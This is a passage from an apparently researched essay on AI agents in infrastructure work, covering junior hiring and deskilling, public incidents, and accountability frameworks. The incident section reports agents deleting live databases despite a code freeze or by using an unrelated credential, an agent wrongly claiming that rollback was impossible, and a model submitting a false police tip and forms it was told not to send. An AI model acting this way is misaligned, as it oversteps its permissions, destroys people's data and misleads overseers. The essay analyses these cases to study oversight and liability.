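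The most serious challenge comes from earlier recessions. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) used public US data and applied the same classification of exposed jobs to those recessions. Young workers' employment in exposed industries recently fell by about 16% relative to other industries and older workers. By the same measure, it fell by about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession, when generative AI could not have been the cause. However, older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, whereas this time they appear not to have. In a second public data set, the relative decline was about 12%, but it shrank to 2% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero when Meng and Chen combined the data differently.

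Studies that observe which firms use AI have found mixed results for junior employment. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment in firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors. It also reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found AI adoption was not the main cause of falling early-career employment in Denmark. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence that junior hiring slowed at UK firms highly exposed to AI. Meng and Chen, however, cite a study by Baird and colleagues in which firms that adopted the coding assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers.

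Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. Among firms that hire entry-level staff, 63% expected AI to have no effect on that hiring over the next two years, 31.3% expected a decrease and 5.5% an increase. For experienced staff, 24.9% expected a decrease and 10.1% an increase. The survey also asked managers to imagine needing more capacity for either standardised work or work that needs judgement and knowledge of the context, assigned at random. Managers were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of a new recruit for the second kind. This preference would protect juniors who do complex work, but many juniors begin with standardised work.

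Few of these figures are specifically about operators. AWS and Microsoft made their operations agents generally available only in 2026, too late to explain most of a decline that began years earlier. The data support the weaker claim that US employers have recently hired fewer young people into software jobs. If that continues, there will be fewer experienced people later, whether or not AI is the cause.

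### A staffing model

A simple model shows how long a company could go without hiring before anyone noticed. Suppose it has 100 experts, 8% of them leave each year, and a recruit takes six years to become an expert. To keep 100 experts, the company hires eight recruits a year and has 48 in training at any time. Then it stops hiring because agents can do the recruits' work.

For six years the number of experts does not change, because the recruits already in training keep qualifying. The payroll meanwhile shrinks from 148 people to 100, so the decision looks like a clear success. After that, nobody replaces the experts who leave, and the number remaining t years after the hiring stopped is

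$$E(t) = 100 \times 0.92^{\,t-6} \qquad (t \ge 6).$$

The table also shows what happens if the company merely cuts its hiring to half, or to four fifths, of the usual level.

| Years after the cut | No hiring | Half the usual hiring | Four fifths of the usual hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 72 | 86 | 94 |
| 16 | 43 | 72 | 89 |
| 26 | 19 | 59 | 84 |

The company cannot correct its mistake quickly. Suppose that after eight years, when 85 experts remain, it goes back to hiring eight recruits a year. The first of them qualify in year 14, when only 51 experts remain. Eight years later, the number has recovered only to 75.

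These numbers are illustrative, and several assumptions make them pessimistic. The company might hire experts from elsewhere, although the industry as a whole cannot do that if every company has stopped training them. Higher pay might persuade people to stay, and if only 4% left each year after year six, 66 would remain in year 16 instead of 43. The company may also need fewer experts. If its agents were good enough for 40 people to run everything, there would be no shortage in year 16. The model is too optimistic in one respect, because it counts everyone who remains as fully skilled, even after 16 years of watching agents do the work.

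The evidence on hiring suggests something milder than a total halt. A one-fifth cut in hiring, roughly the shortfall in young workers' employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured, would still leave 89 experts after 16 years. That would be a problem for some companies but hardly a loss of control over information infrastructure.

### Cheap work and expensive checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) places the training of juniors within a wider economic theory that compares the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. Suppose an agent can write a firewall change for a few cents and a senior engineer needs 15 minutes to check it. Better models keep reducing the cost of writing the change, but the check still takes about 15 minutes because it depends on how fast a person can read and think. The gap between what agents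 can do and what people can afford to check therefore grows. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into what the paper calls the "Runaway Risk Zone".

They argue that two processes make the shortage of checkers worse. The "Missing Junior Loop" is much like the staffing model: people acquire expertise by doing routine work, so a company that automates that work also stops producing people who could verify the rest. In the "Codifier's Curse", existing experts write down what they know and so create the material that trains their replacements. The written procedures in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* could have this effect. The paper presents them as a benefit because they preserve knowledge that used to exist only in senior engineers' heads, but once that knowledge is written down, the company also has less reason to keep those engineers.

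Competition may not correct this. A company that skips training saves money immediately and can hope to recruit experts trained by its competitors. Each company has the same incentive, so the industry can end up with too few experts even if every manager understands the danger. Catalini and colleagues similarly argue that a company that deploys unverified work keeps the gains while others bear part of the risk.

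The theory explains how a shortage could arise but does not estimate when it would happen or how large it would be. It also assumes that people gain expertise mainly through routine work. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect people to gain it much faster by practicing in AI-generated simulations, which would weaken the Missing Junior Loop.

### Whether the loss can be reversed

Skill loss is easiest to repair when an individual is merely out of practice. The colonoscopy results, if they reflect a real decline, concern doctors who still understood their job and might recover their skills by working unaided for a while. Companies can prevent or repair this kind of loss with drills, rotation and protected training posts.

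Rebuilding a missing generation of experts takes longer because recruits need teachers. In the staffing model, 100 experts teach 48 recruits. If the company waits until only 43 experts remain and each can teach no more recruits than before, it can train about 21 people at once. Once recruits begin to qualify, training 21 at a time is enough to replace the experts who leave but not to restore the missing 57. To do that, the company would have to teach more recruits per expert or find another way to teach them.

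Knowledge of a particular company's systems may be the hardest to recover. A course can teach someone how databases work, but not why an engineer set an odd limit on one in 2019. If nobody recorded the reason and everyone who knew it has left, the company has to work it out by experiment, possibly on a live service. Agents could help by searching old code and incident records for clues. The company could also replace a system nobody understands with a simpler one, at considerable expense.

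### When a system no longer needs its workers

A shortage of experts would also affect how much influence people have. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human labour. For example, a state that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and cooperative. If AI did the work, that reason would weaken, even if nobody decided to ignore the public. The paper predicts that competition will push companies to replace human labour with AI. It also describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop developing a skill because they expect AI to take it over. That could produce a shortage of experts before AI agents were able to fill it.

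A company that needs its operators to run information infrastructure has to listen when several of them refuse to release a change they think is dangerous, or threaten to resign over it. If agents can make the change without them, the company can ignore the objection. Operators would then lose an informal power to stop changes, which diagrams of approval gates don't show. Kulveit and colleagues write about whole societies, so applying their argument to a single company extends it.

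Even the narrow version faces good objections. Companies respond to other groups besides their workers. A bank whose payments fail will lose customers and hear from regulators, whoever runs its servers. Operators also sometimes use their influence to protect their own jobs or habits rather than the public. And they are a small part of the workforce, so replacing them would not make the whole economy independent of human labour. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that customers and voters lose influence too as AI takes over more of the economy, but that much larger claim depends on changes far beyond the operation of computer systems. They concede that societies that depended on human labour have still treated people terribly, which suggests that this protection was never very reliable.

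### The case for letting old skills go

Deskilling is not always a loss, because people who supervise agents may develop other skills, such as setting useful limits or recognising the kinds of mistake a particular model makes. Managers in Rost and Stephany's study rated human review of AI output as highly important even for standardised tasks, at 4.3 out of 5, so there should be demand for people who can do it. Rost and Stephany also describe a possible "seniorisation" of junior jobs, in which beginners start with work that needs judgement. They cite a study of software vacancies which found that the remaining junior roles required more experience and problem-solving. Some recruits may thrive in such roles, but somebody still has to give them the experience the roles require.

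AI may be able to help people build skills. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews trials with very different results. In one, about a thousand secondary-school students practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. Those whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam. In another trial, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation, a very large effect. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) also found that students with access to AI learned more, and a smaller gain remained a week later.

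Fan concludes that the results seem to depend on who does the thinking, though no trial has established this directly, and that the evidence doesn't support a claim about whole populations in either direction. For operators, the promising arrangement is for the person to diagnose and the AI to comment. They could practice this in the sandboxes that researchers use to test agents, which can produce a realistic fault on demand and check the repair. If such practice cut the training time for new recruits from six years to three, the company that resumed hiring in year eight would have its first new experts in year 11, with 66 experts remaining rather than 51. But a company has to choose to use its agents this way, and trainees learn very little when an agent fixes an incident before they have finished reading the alert.

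The history of computing is another reason for optimism. Programmers once wrote processor instructions by hand. Compilers now generate those instructions from code that people can read, and few programmers can still write them, but software has not suffered much. Because of cloud services, most companies likewise no longer need someone who can replace a failed disk. Specialists kept both skills, and everyone else learned more useful ones.

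Operators may lose their skills, much as programmers stopped learning machine instructions once they had compilers, but an agent is not yet much like a compiler. A compiler follows fixed rules, so a few specialists can find its errors for everyone who uses it. An agent's repair depends on the system it is working on and can vary between attempts. The best model in Incident-Arena failed about four trials in ten on average, and programmers would probably still have needed to learn machine instructions if compilers had failed that often.

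The dangerous period is therefore when agents are good enough that operators rarely practise, but not good enough to replace the operators. If this period lasts five years, the staffing model predicts no loss of experts, and the main concern is that they get out of practice. If it lasts twenty, a company that stopped hiring at the start would have lost about two thirds of its experts while it still needed them. Agents are improving quickly enough to make the shorter period plausible. Even with very reliable agents, though, a company would still need some people, because a vendor outage could disable its agents at the same time as the systems they are supposed to repair.

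## What went wrong when AI agents changed live systems

Between July 2025 and July 2026, AI agents or AI advice contributed to at least five publicly reported failures on live systems. In four of them, an agent could do something the people in charge had not meant to allow. The fourth premise of the oversight argument, that agents' errors reach live systems and spread, is therefore partly documented. It is harder to establish how far the errors spread and whether people would have made fewer.

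### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a network for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live database anyway. Prisma, which sells database software, cites the case on its blog as one of several. The agent had direct access to the database, so the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. Lemkin was directing the work himself but had no chance to refuse the command. By his account, the agent admitted the deletion when he questioned it and told him, wrongly, that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered the data, which he might have given up on if he had relied on the agent's report.

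The PocketOS case is better documented. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. According to PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the service for testing changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

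To do that it needed a token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He did not know that it also gave full access to the account, including the power to delete live data. One command took nine seconds to remove the database and the backups stored with it.

Nobody can read and refuse a command in that time unless the agent has to wait for approval, and Crane does not say whether Cursor had to ask before running commands. Railway's own system asked for no confirmation. Abdelwahab of Railway explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume on the company's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. People could therefore only prevent the harm by limiting what the token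 could do beforehand, or reduce it by restoring the data afterwards.

Crane found out almost immediately and publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup. The next day, a Saturday, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were, so Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. By 27 April Railway had restored the lost data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

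Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane writes that every Railway token in effect gives full access and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project, but concedes that the token-creation process did not make this option obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. On either account, a customer could easily give an agent the power to delete everything.

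Railway also had reason to know about the danger. In a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that the same command deletes data immediately and permanently. Railway extended its 48-hour delay to such commands only after Crane's post had spread widely.

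When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands the user had not requested. This explanation is weaker evidence than a confession, which is what Crane calls it, because a language model generates explanations the same way it generates any other text, and the conversation already included the outcome. The explanation is at least plausible, since the agents in Ji and colleagues' tests were hardly more cautious when a task involved a production system.

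### The dispute between Amazon and the Financial Times

AWS Cost Explorer shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. In mid-December 2025, the service was interrupted in one of Amazon's 39 cloud regions after engineers let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make some changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the interruption mostly affected China. In early March 2026, Amazon's online store had several outages. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, more than 22,000 users reported problems during one of them, and customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts.

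The Financial Times, relying on unnamed employees and internal documents, reported that AI had contributed to failures in both periods. Amazon published rebuttals around 20 February and on 11 March. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, treats them as a sign that Amazon was on the defensive. The table compares Amazon's replies with the newspaper's account, as The Decoder and Rogelberg report it.

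| Point in dispute | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the December interruption | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Its cause | Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | An engineer's role had the wrong permissions |
| A second AWS outage involving AI | Several employees confirmed one | "Entirely false" |
| AI's part in the March outages | A briefing linked a "trend of incidents" partly to AI-assisted changes | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
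| New approval rule | Senior engineers must sign off AI-assisted changes by less senior colleagues | No such rule |

AWS told The Stack that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a summary of press coverage, adds that Kiro's changes normally need sign-off from two people, but that the agent had the permissions of the engineer running it. That engineer was best placed to stop it. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention" and that the resulting outages were small but "entirely foreseeable". Amazon wrote an internal report on the incident, but its public statement leaves out how engineers noticed the interruption and restored the service.

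The two explanations are compatible, since a deletion of this kind requires both the permission to delete and a decision to do it:

$$P(\text{deletion}) = P(\text{role too broad}) \times P(\text{choice to delete} \mid \text{role too broad})$$

Amazon's explanation is about the first factor and the newspaper's is about the second. Amazon is right that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, but that does not show how likely each was. Suppose one role in twenty is too broad, and that an engineer with such a role wrongly deletes an environment once in 100,000 jobs, while an agent with the same role does so once in 1,000. The engineer would then cause one deletion in two million jobs and the agent one in 20,000, although the access settings were equally bad. These figures are invented, but they show how careless permissions could cause a company little trouble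 for years and then become dangerous once it introduced agents. If agents were as careful as engineers, Amazon's explanation would be sufficient.

Both sides also have a stake in how the outage is explained. Amazon sells Kiro, while employees who dislike the company's push for AI might describe an outage in the worst light. Amazon's statement does not deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment. The company responded by requiring peer review before anyone gets access to production, which is sensible whichever explanation is right. The Stack notes that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents' access.

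The dispute over the March outages is harder to resolve. Amazon says they were separate and unrelated, and that only one involved an AI tool. In that outage, by Amazon's account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames its own systems for letting one team's mistake spread further than it should have. It did not say which outage this was or how its engineers noticed and ended it.

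If Amazon's description of that incident is right, the tool had no authority to change anything. An engineer carried out its advice and could have rejected it. Confining AI to advice therefore does not keep its errors away from live systems. The engineer may have lacked the knowledge to see that the wiki was out of date, or the time to check. An engineer who read the old wiki directly might have made the same mistake, but would have had a better chance of noticing the date on the page.

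The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents the approval rule as already in force. Rogelberg describes an email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly planned to use part of a weekly meeting to introduce it. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement. All three accounts could be nearly right if Amazon's managers discussed the rule and then dropped it. Amazon also notes that the Financial Times corrected parts of its initial report.

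### A false report that nobody noticed for 72 days

The failures at PocketOS and Amazon interrupted services, which gave people a reason to investigate. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model did something wrong without breaking anything, and nobody noticed for ten weeks.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in a witness form, claimed to have seen someone matching the description, and submitted it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive". The list did not rule out submitting ordinary forms, and the model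 had to judge for itself whether a form was destructive.

No person had to approve the submission. On the police side, software marked the notification email as spam, and no officer read it. Anthropic's test logs and the police tip database both recorded what had happened, but neither organisation had an alarm to draw attention to it.

Novaknown gives this timeline:

- In July, Anthropic began reviewing old test records, starting with its cybersecurity tests.
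- On 28 September, 72 days after the tip, the review reached this test, which Anthropic had classed as lower-risk. Anthropic found the tip and shut the test down the same day.
- On 7 October, nine days later, Anthropic told the police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms that date.

The police then found the tip in their records. Officers had never acted on it, and no service needed to be restored. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic replied that it had notified the police as soon as it finished its technical review, and that Claude seemed only to have been producing example content. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the effects of this and similar cases as minimal. That is accurate for this case, but the harm stayed small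 because of a spam filter and the police's own procedures, neither of which Anthropic controlled.

The same delay allowed other errors to repeat. Novaknown reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill out forms and stop before the last step, but Claude submitted them several times because it expected another confirmation page.

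This test examined how a model uses websites, and the agent was not running anyone's infrastructure, but the test is relevant to detecting harmful changes. Operators have alerts for slow payments and missing databases, but many harmful changes leave a service running normally. An agent that gives the wrong person access to a customer database, or opens a firewall further than necessary, causes no outage. Operators may not find out until an audit or attack months later. A company that judges its agents by how rarely services fail would miss these errors.

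### Two outages without AI

Two much larger failures in November 2026 followed changes of a kind operators have made for decades. On 12 November Microsoft's cloud office services failed worldwide for about a day. The next day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures nationwide for more than four hours. In *When nobody checks the work*, Roda notes that nobody has linked either failure to AI and that both began with a routine change whose effects existing safeguards did not detect or contain.

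Microsoft initially said that a network upgrade had introduced a fault, which caused no trouble until a later change exposed it. The company has stated that AI agents played no part. The DynamoDB failure of October 2025 also came from an old defect.

The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that technicians had tried to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October and failed. When they returned on 13 November, a flaw in the fibre-optic line still kept the router from configuring properly, but the technician "ultimately forced it through" (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). According to Bedford, the installation set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, and the flood spread through the network until controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centres had unreliable radar and communications. L3Harris,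 the contractor that runs the network, instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Roda also faults the design, because the FAA's backup communications ran on the same network, leaving it no independent system to fall back on.

The technician made much the same mistake as the agent at PocketOS. Both met an obstacle in a routine job and pushed on instead of stopping to ask. Anthropic calls this "persistence" in its own models and is changing their training to reduce it, but people clearly do it too. The main difference is speed. The agent took seconds, while 23 days passed between the two attempts in Arkansas. That gave people enough time to test the line and find the fault, but they did not find it.

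The lesson Roda draws for AI from these outages is that people's capacity to review changes has to keep up with the tools that produce them. That may well be right, but neither outage is good evidence for it, because neither seems to have been caused by reviewers having too many changes to read. They are better evidence that one approved change can still do enormous harm when the systems around it spread the failure.

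There is little evidence on whether understaffing contributed to these failures. Bedford blamed a flawed line and a forced installation, which suggests poor judgement or procedure rather than too few technicians. Rogelberg reports that Amazon cut 16,000 jobs in January 2026, about two months before the retail outages. The timing is consistent with the loss of people who would have caught the errors, but Rogelberg offers no evidence that the cuts affected their teams.

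The two conventional outages cut off service to far more users than any failure in which an agent is known to have acted by itself. Kiro affected one billing tool in one region, and the PocketOS agent affected one company and its customers. These cases support the fourth premise's claim that agents' errors reach live systems, but the evidence that such errors spread widely comes mostly from conventional automation and human changes. The agents' failures may have been smaller because companies have given agents little authority over shared networks, rather than because agents are more careful. An agent with the Arkansas technician's access could have set off the same flood.

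### What incident reports can't measure

Comparing agents with people requires knowing how many changes each made and how many of those caused harm. Nobody has published these figures for agents, and a count of public incidents can't replace them, because some failures may never become public. Suppose that people cause one serious failure in every 20,000 changes, and that agents have made a million changes with five publicly known failures. The agents' apparent failure rate would be one in 200,000, a tenth of the rate for people. But if only one failure in fifty became public, agents would have caused 250 failures, or one in every 4,000 changes, which is five times the rate for people.

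L3Harris says it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. The failure in Arkansas therefore looks rare, but a low failure rate is less reassuring when a single failure can stop a country's flights. The closest equivalent for AI is Microsoft's count of the incidents its agents have mitigated, which doesn't include failures.

A company can calculate how much experience it would need. If each change independently has a probability p of causing a serious failure, the chance of n changes in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below one in 10,000, the company must see about 30,000 changes without a serious failure. Microsoft's agents may have done enough work to pass such a test, if Microsoft published the full record. PocketOS could not have run it in any reasonable time. The calculation also assumes that the agent stays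 the same, and a new model from the vendor would undermine that assumption.

The way cases become public distorts the sample as well. Lemkin and Crane each ran a business and described their losses on social media, the December interruption came out because employees talked to a newspaper, and Anthropic reported the police tip itself. According to The Stack, only about one AWS incident a year gets a full public report, although AWS reviews many more internally. A large operator whose agent made a similar mistake would have little reason to announce it if customers had not noticed. But a deletion by an AI is more newsworthy than one by an engineer, so human mistakes may be even less visible.

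Small cases turn up in support forums, where nobody checks them. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, denseflux reports that an agent connected a new program to the live database instead of an empty one and overwrote it. The user had no backup because their cheaper plan did not include backups. That report is believable, but when danniel-porto posted *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* in May 2026, Railway replied automatically that the screenshots showed the changes as discarded, so the agent had never applied them. Counting both as deletions would probably overstate the number by one, though the automated reply could be wrong.

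Incident databases collect such reports but share their weaknesses. The OECD, which its member governments fund, runs a monitor that finds incidents in the news and summarises them with AI. Its entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss", which is what Crane believed before Railway recovered the data. The nonprofit AI Incident Database mentions the recovery in its entry *Railway API* and labels the deletion as reported rather than established. Both databases are useful for finding cases and learning how they happened, but they can't show how often agents' changes go wrong because they don't record the changes that went well.

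Much of the other writing about these incidents comes from companies that sell related products. Prisma lists deleted databases in an article promoting a version of its software that it says prevents them, and Abdelwahab's account of PocketOS ends by recommending Railway's own agent tools. The technical details may be accurate, but these companies have little reason to write about periods when agents caused no trouble. To settle the question, a survey would need to ask a random sample of companies for all the changes their agents and operators had made, including harmless ones, and take no funding from anyone who sells agents or protection against them.

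## Who answers when an AI agent causes harm

The fifth premise of the oversight argument is that nobody is clearly answerable when an agent does harm, so there is little pressure to correct bad oversight. An invented case helps to test it. A large private hospital in the EU keeps its patient records with a cloud provider. One of its engineers asks an AI agent to delete old test copies of the records database. The agent runs with the engineer's permissions, which also allow it to delete live data. It mistakes the live database for a test copy and deletes it. The hospital takes two days to restore the records from a backup. During that time, a doctor who cannot open a patient's file gives the patient a drug she is allergic to, and she spends a week in intensive care.

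Besides the engineer and the hospital, three companies were involved. The cloud provider's system carried out the deletion immediately, the agent vendor sold the hospital the agent, and the model developer trained the model that chose the command.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

A party is causally responsible if something it did or failed to do contributed to the harm. This is true of all five parties and of the agent. Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame, which on the usual view requires some control over what happened and some knowledge of what might follow. Legal responsibility, or liability, means that the law can make a party pay compensation or a penalty, and some laws do so even when the party was not at fault. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct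 to another, who can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences.

A party can have one of these without the others. The engineer may deserve some blame and still pay nothing, because the law usually makes employers pay for their employees' mistakes at work. The vendor might settle the patient's claim without admitting anything or explaining what its agent did. She would have her money, but nobody would have accounted to her for the deletion, and other hospitals would learn nothing from it.

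### Matthias's responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody can be responsible comes from Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Blaming someone for what a machine does is fair only if that person could know enough about its behaviour and could control it.
2. A machine that learns after it leaves the factory behaves in ways that neither its maker nor its user can fully predict or control.
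3. For some of that machine's actions, it is therefore unfair to blame anyone.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. The argument was about machines that learn, but it applies to the hospital's agent even if the agent never adapts, because neither the engineer nor the model developer could have predicted which command it would choose.

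The usual objection is that the first step asks for too much foresight. The engineer did not need to predict the exact command, only that an agent able to delete live data might delete the wrong thing. After the PocketOS deletion, that was easy to foresee. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, make a similar point about an agent that deletes a live system: a person defined its permissions, a person designed its training and a person authorised its use. They argue that calling the agent "autonomous" hides these choices, because philosophers use that word for a being that can hold itself to moral principles. (The same article calls such failures "everyone's and no one's", which is hard to square with its own list of the people who made the choices.)

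The objection is weaker if everyone was careful. Suppose the hospital had limited the agent to test databases, the cloud provider had tested its access controls, and the agent deleted the live records anyway through a flaw that nobody had found. Perhaps nobody would then deserve blame. But bridges and drugs can also harm people after their makers took every reasonable precaution, and few conclude that society must give them up. The law can require someone to pay even if nobody was at fault.

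Courts have also shown little interest in holding a machine responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a refund. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The claim was small and the chatbot had only given advice, but the same reasoning would stop the hospital from blaming its agent.

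Part of the disagreement is over what "the gap" means. Mao and colleagues list four forms, taken from earlier work by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. There may be nobody to blame (a culpability gap), nobody who can explain to those affected what happened (a moral accountability gap), or no public body that citizens can question about it (a public accountability gap). In the fourth form, an active responsibility gap, the people involved do not see preventing the harm as their job. The careful hospital has at most a culpability gap. A hospital has an active responsibility gap if its engineer, security team and vendor each assume that one of the others has restricted the agent. This gap is more dangerous because it exists before anything has gone wrong.

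### Nissenbaum's problem of many hands

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, Nissenbaum (1996) argues that when many people contribute to a computer system, it becomes hard to find one person who both caused the harm and deserves the blame. She discusses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s after a chain of errors in its software, its testing and the handling of complaints. She names three other obstacles to accountability: the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the temptation to blame the computer, and software companies' practice of owning their products while disclaiming liability.

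All four obstacles appear in the hospital case. The deletion happened because the engineer's role was too broad, the agent picked the wrong target, no approval gate stopped it, and the cloud provider deleted the data immediately. Changing any one of these would have saved the records. Each party can therefore truthfully say that the harm would not have happened without somebody else's mistake.

That is a poor excuse, though, because each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. If two people each carelessly leave a gate open and a bull gets out, each is still responsible for the gate they left open. Nissenbaum thought accountability was still possible when many people are involved, and recommended strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for software sold to the public. Another legal tool is joint and several liability, which lets an injured person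 recover the full amount from any one of several liable parties and leaves them to divide the cost among themselves.

The remaining problem is mostly one of proof. The hospital has the record of the engineer's session, the vendor may have the agent's instructions and intermediate steps, the model developer knows which version was running, and the cloud provider logged the deletion. The patient has none of this information, and even the hospital may be unable to find out why the agent picked that database.

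### Elish's moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worried that people may find somebody to blame too easily. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argued, the nearest human may absorb the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, early accounts stressed the operators' errors and gave less attention to confusing instruments and long reliance on automation.

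The hospital's engineer could easily become one. The logs show the deletion under the engineer's name because the agent used the engineer's identity. A manager could call it human error and close the matter, much as Amazon attributed the interruption of its billing tool to an engineer's permissions.

Sometimes, however, the nearest human is at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was crossing the road. US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and named this as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers weakly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Prosecutors did not charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver could have watched the road and so shares the blame, although the case also resembles a crumple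 zone, because monotonous supervision makes distraction likely and the company had designed the job.

Elish's cases show that such misplaced blame occurs, but a few well-known disasters cannot show how often. They suggest that it is fair to judge the engineer by what the engineer could actually have done. An engineer who ignored a warning that the role was too broad deserves some blame, but one who asked for a narrower role and was refused deserves very little. Whoever refused should then be judged in the same way.

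### What the EU's AI Act requires, and of which systems

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers oversight mainly in two articles. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The provider is the company that sells the system under its own name, which here means the agent vendor. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system in a safe state. DATUREX's *Recital 73*, a reprint of part of the Act's explanatory text, adds that where appropriate the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override. A block on deleting live databases would be one example.

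Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a system under their own authority, such as the hospital. Their central duty is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as worded in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs under their control for at least six months. Paragraph 7, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

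Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the hospital's agent probably is not one. Point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems "intended to be used as safety components" in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the Dublin law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls this a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet every condition to be high-risk.

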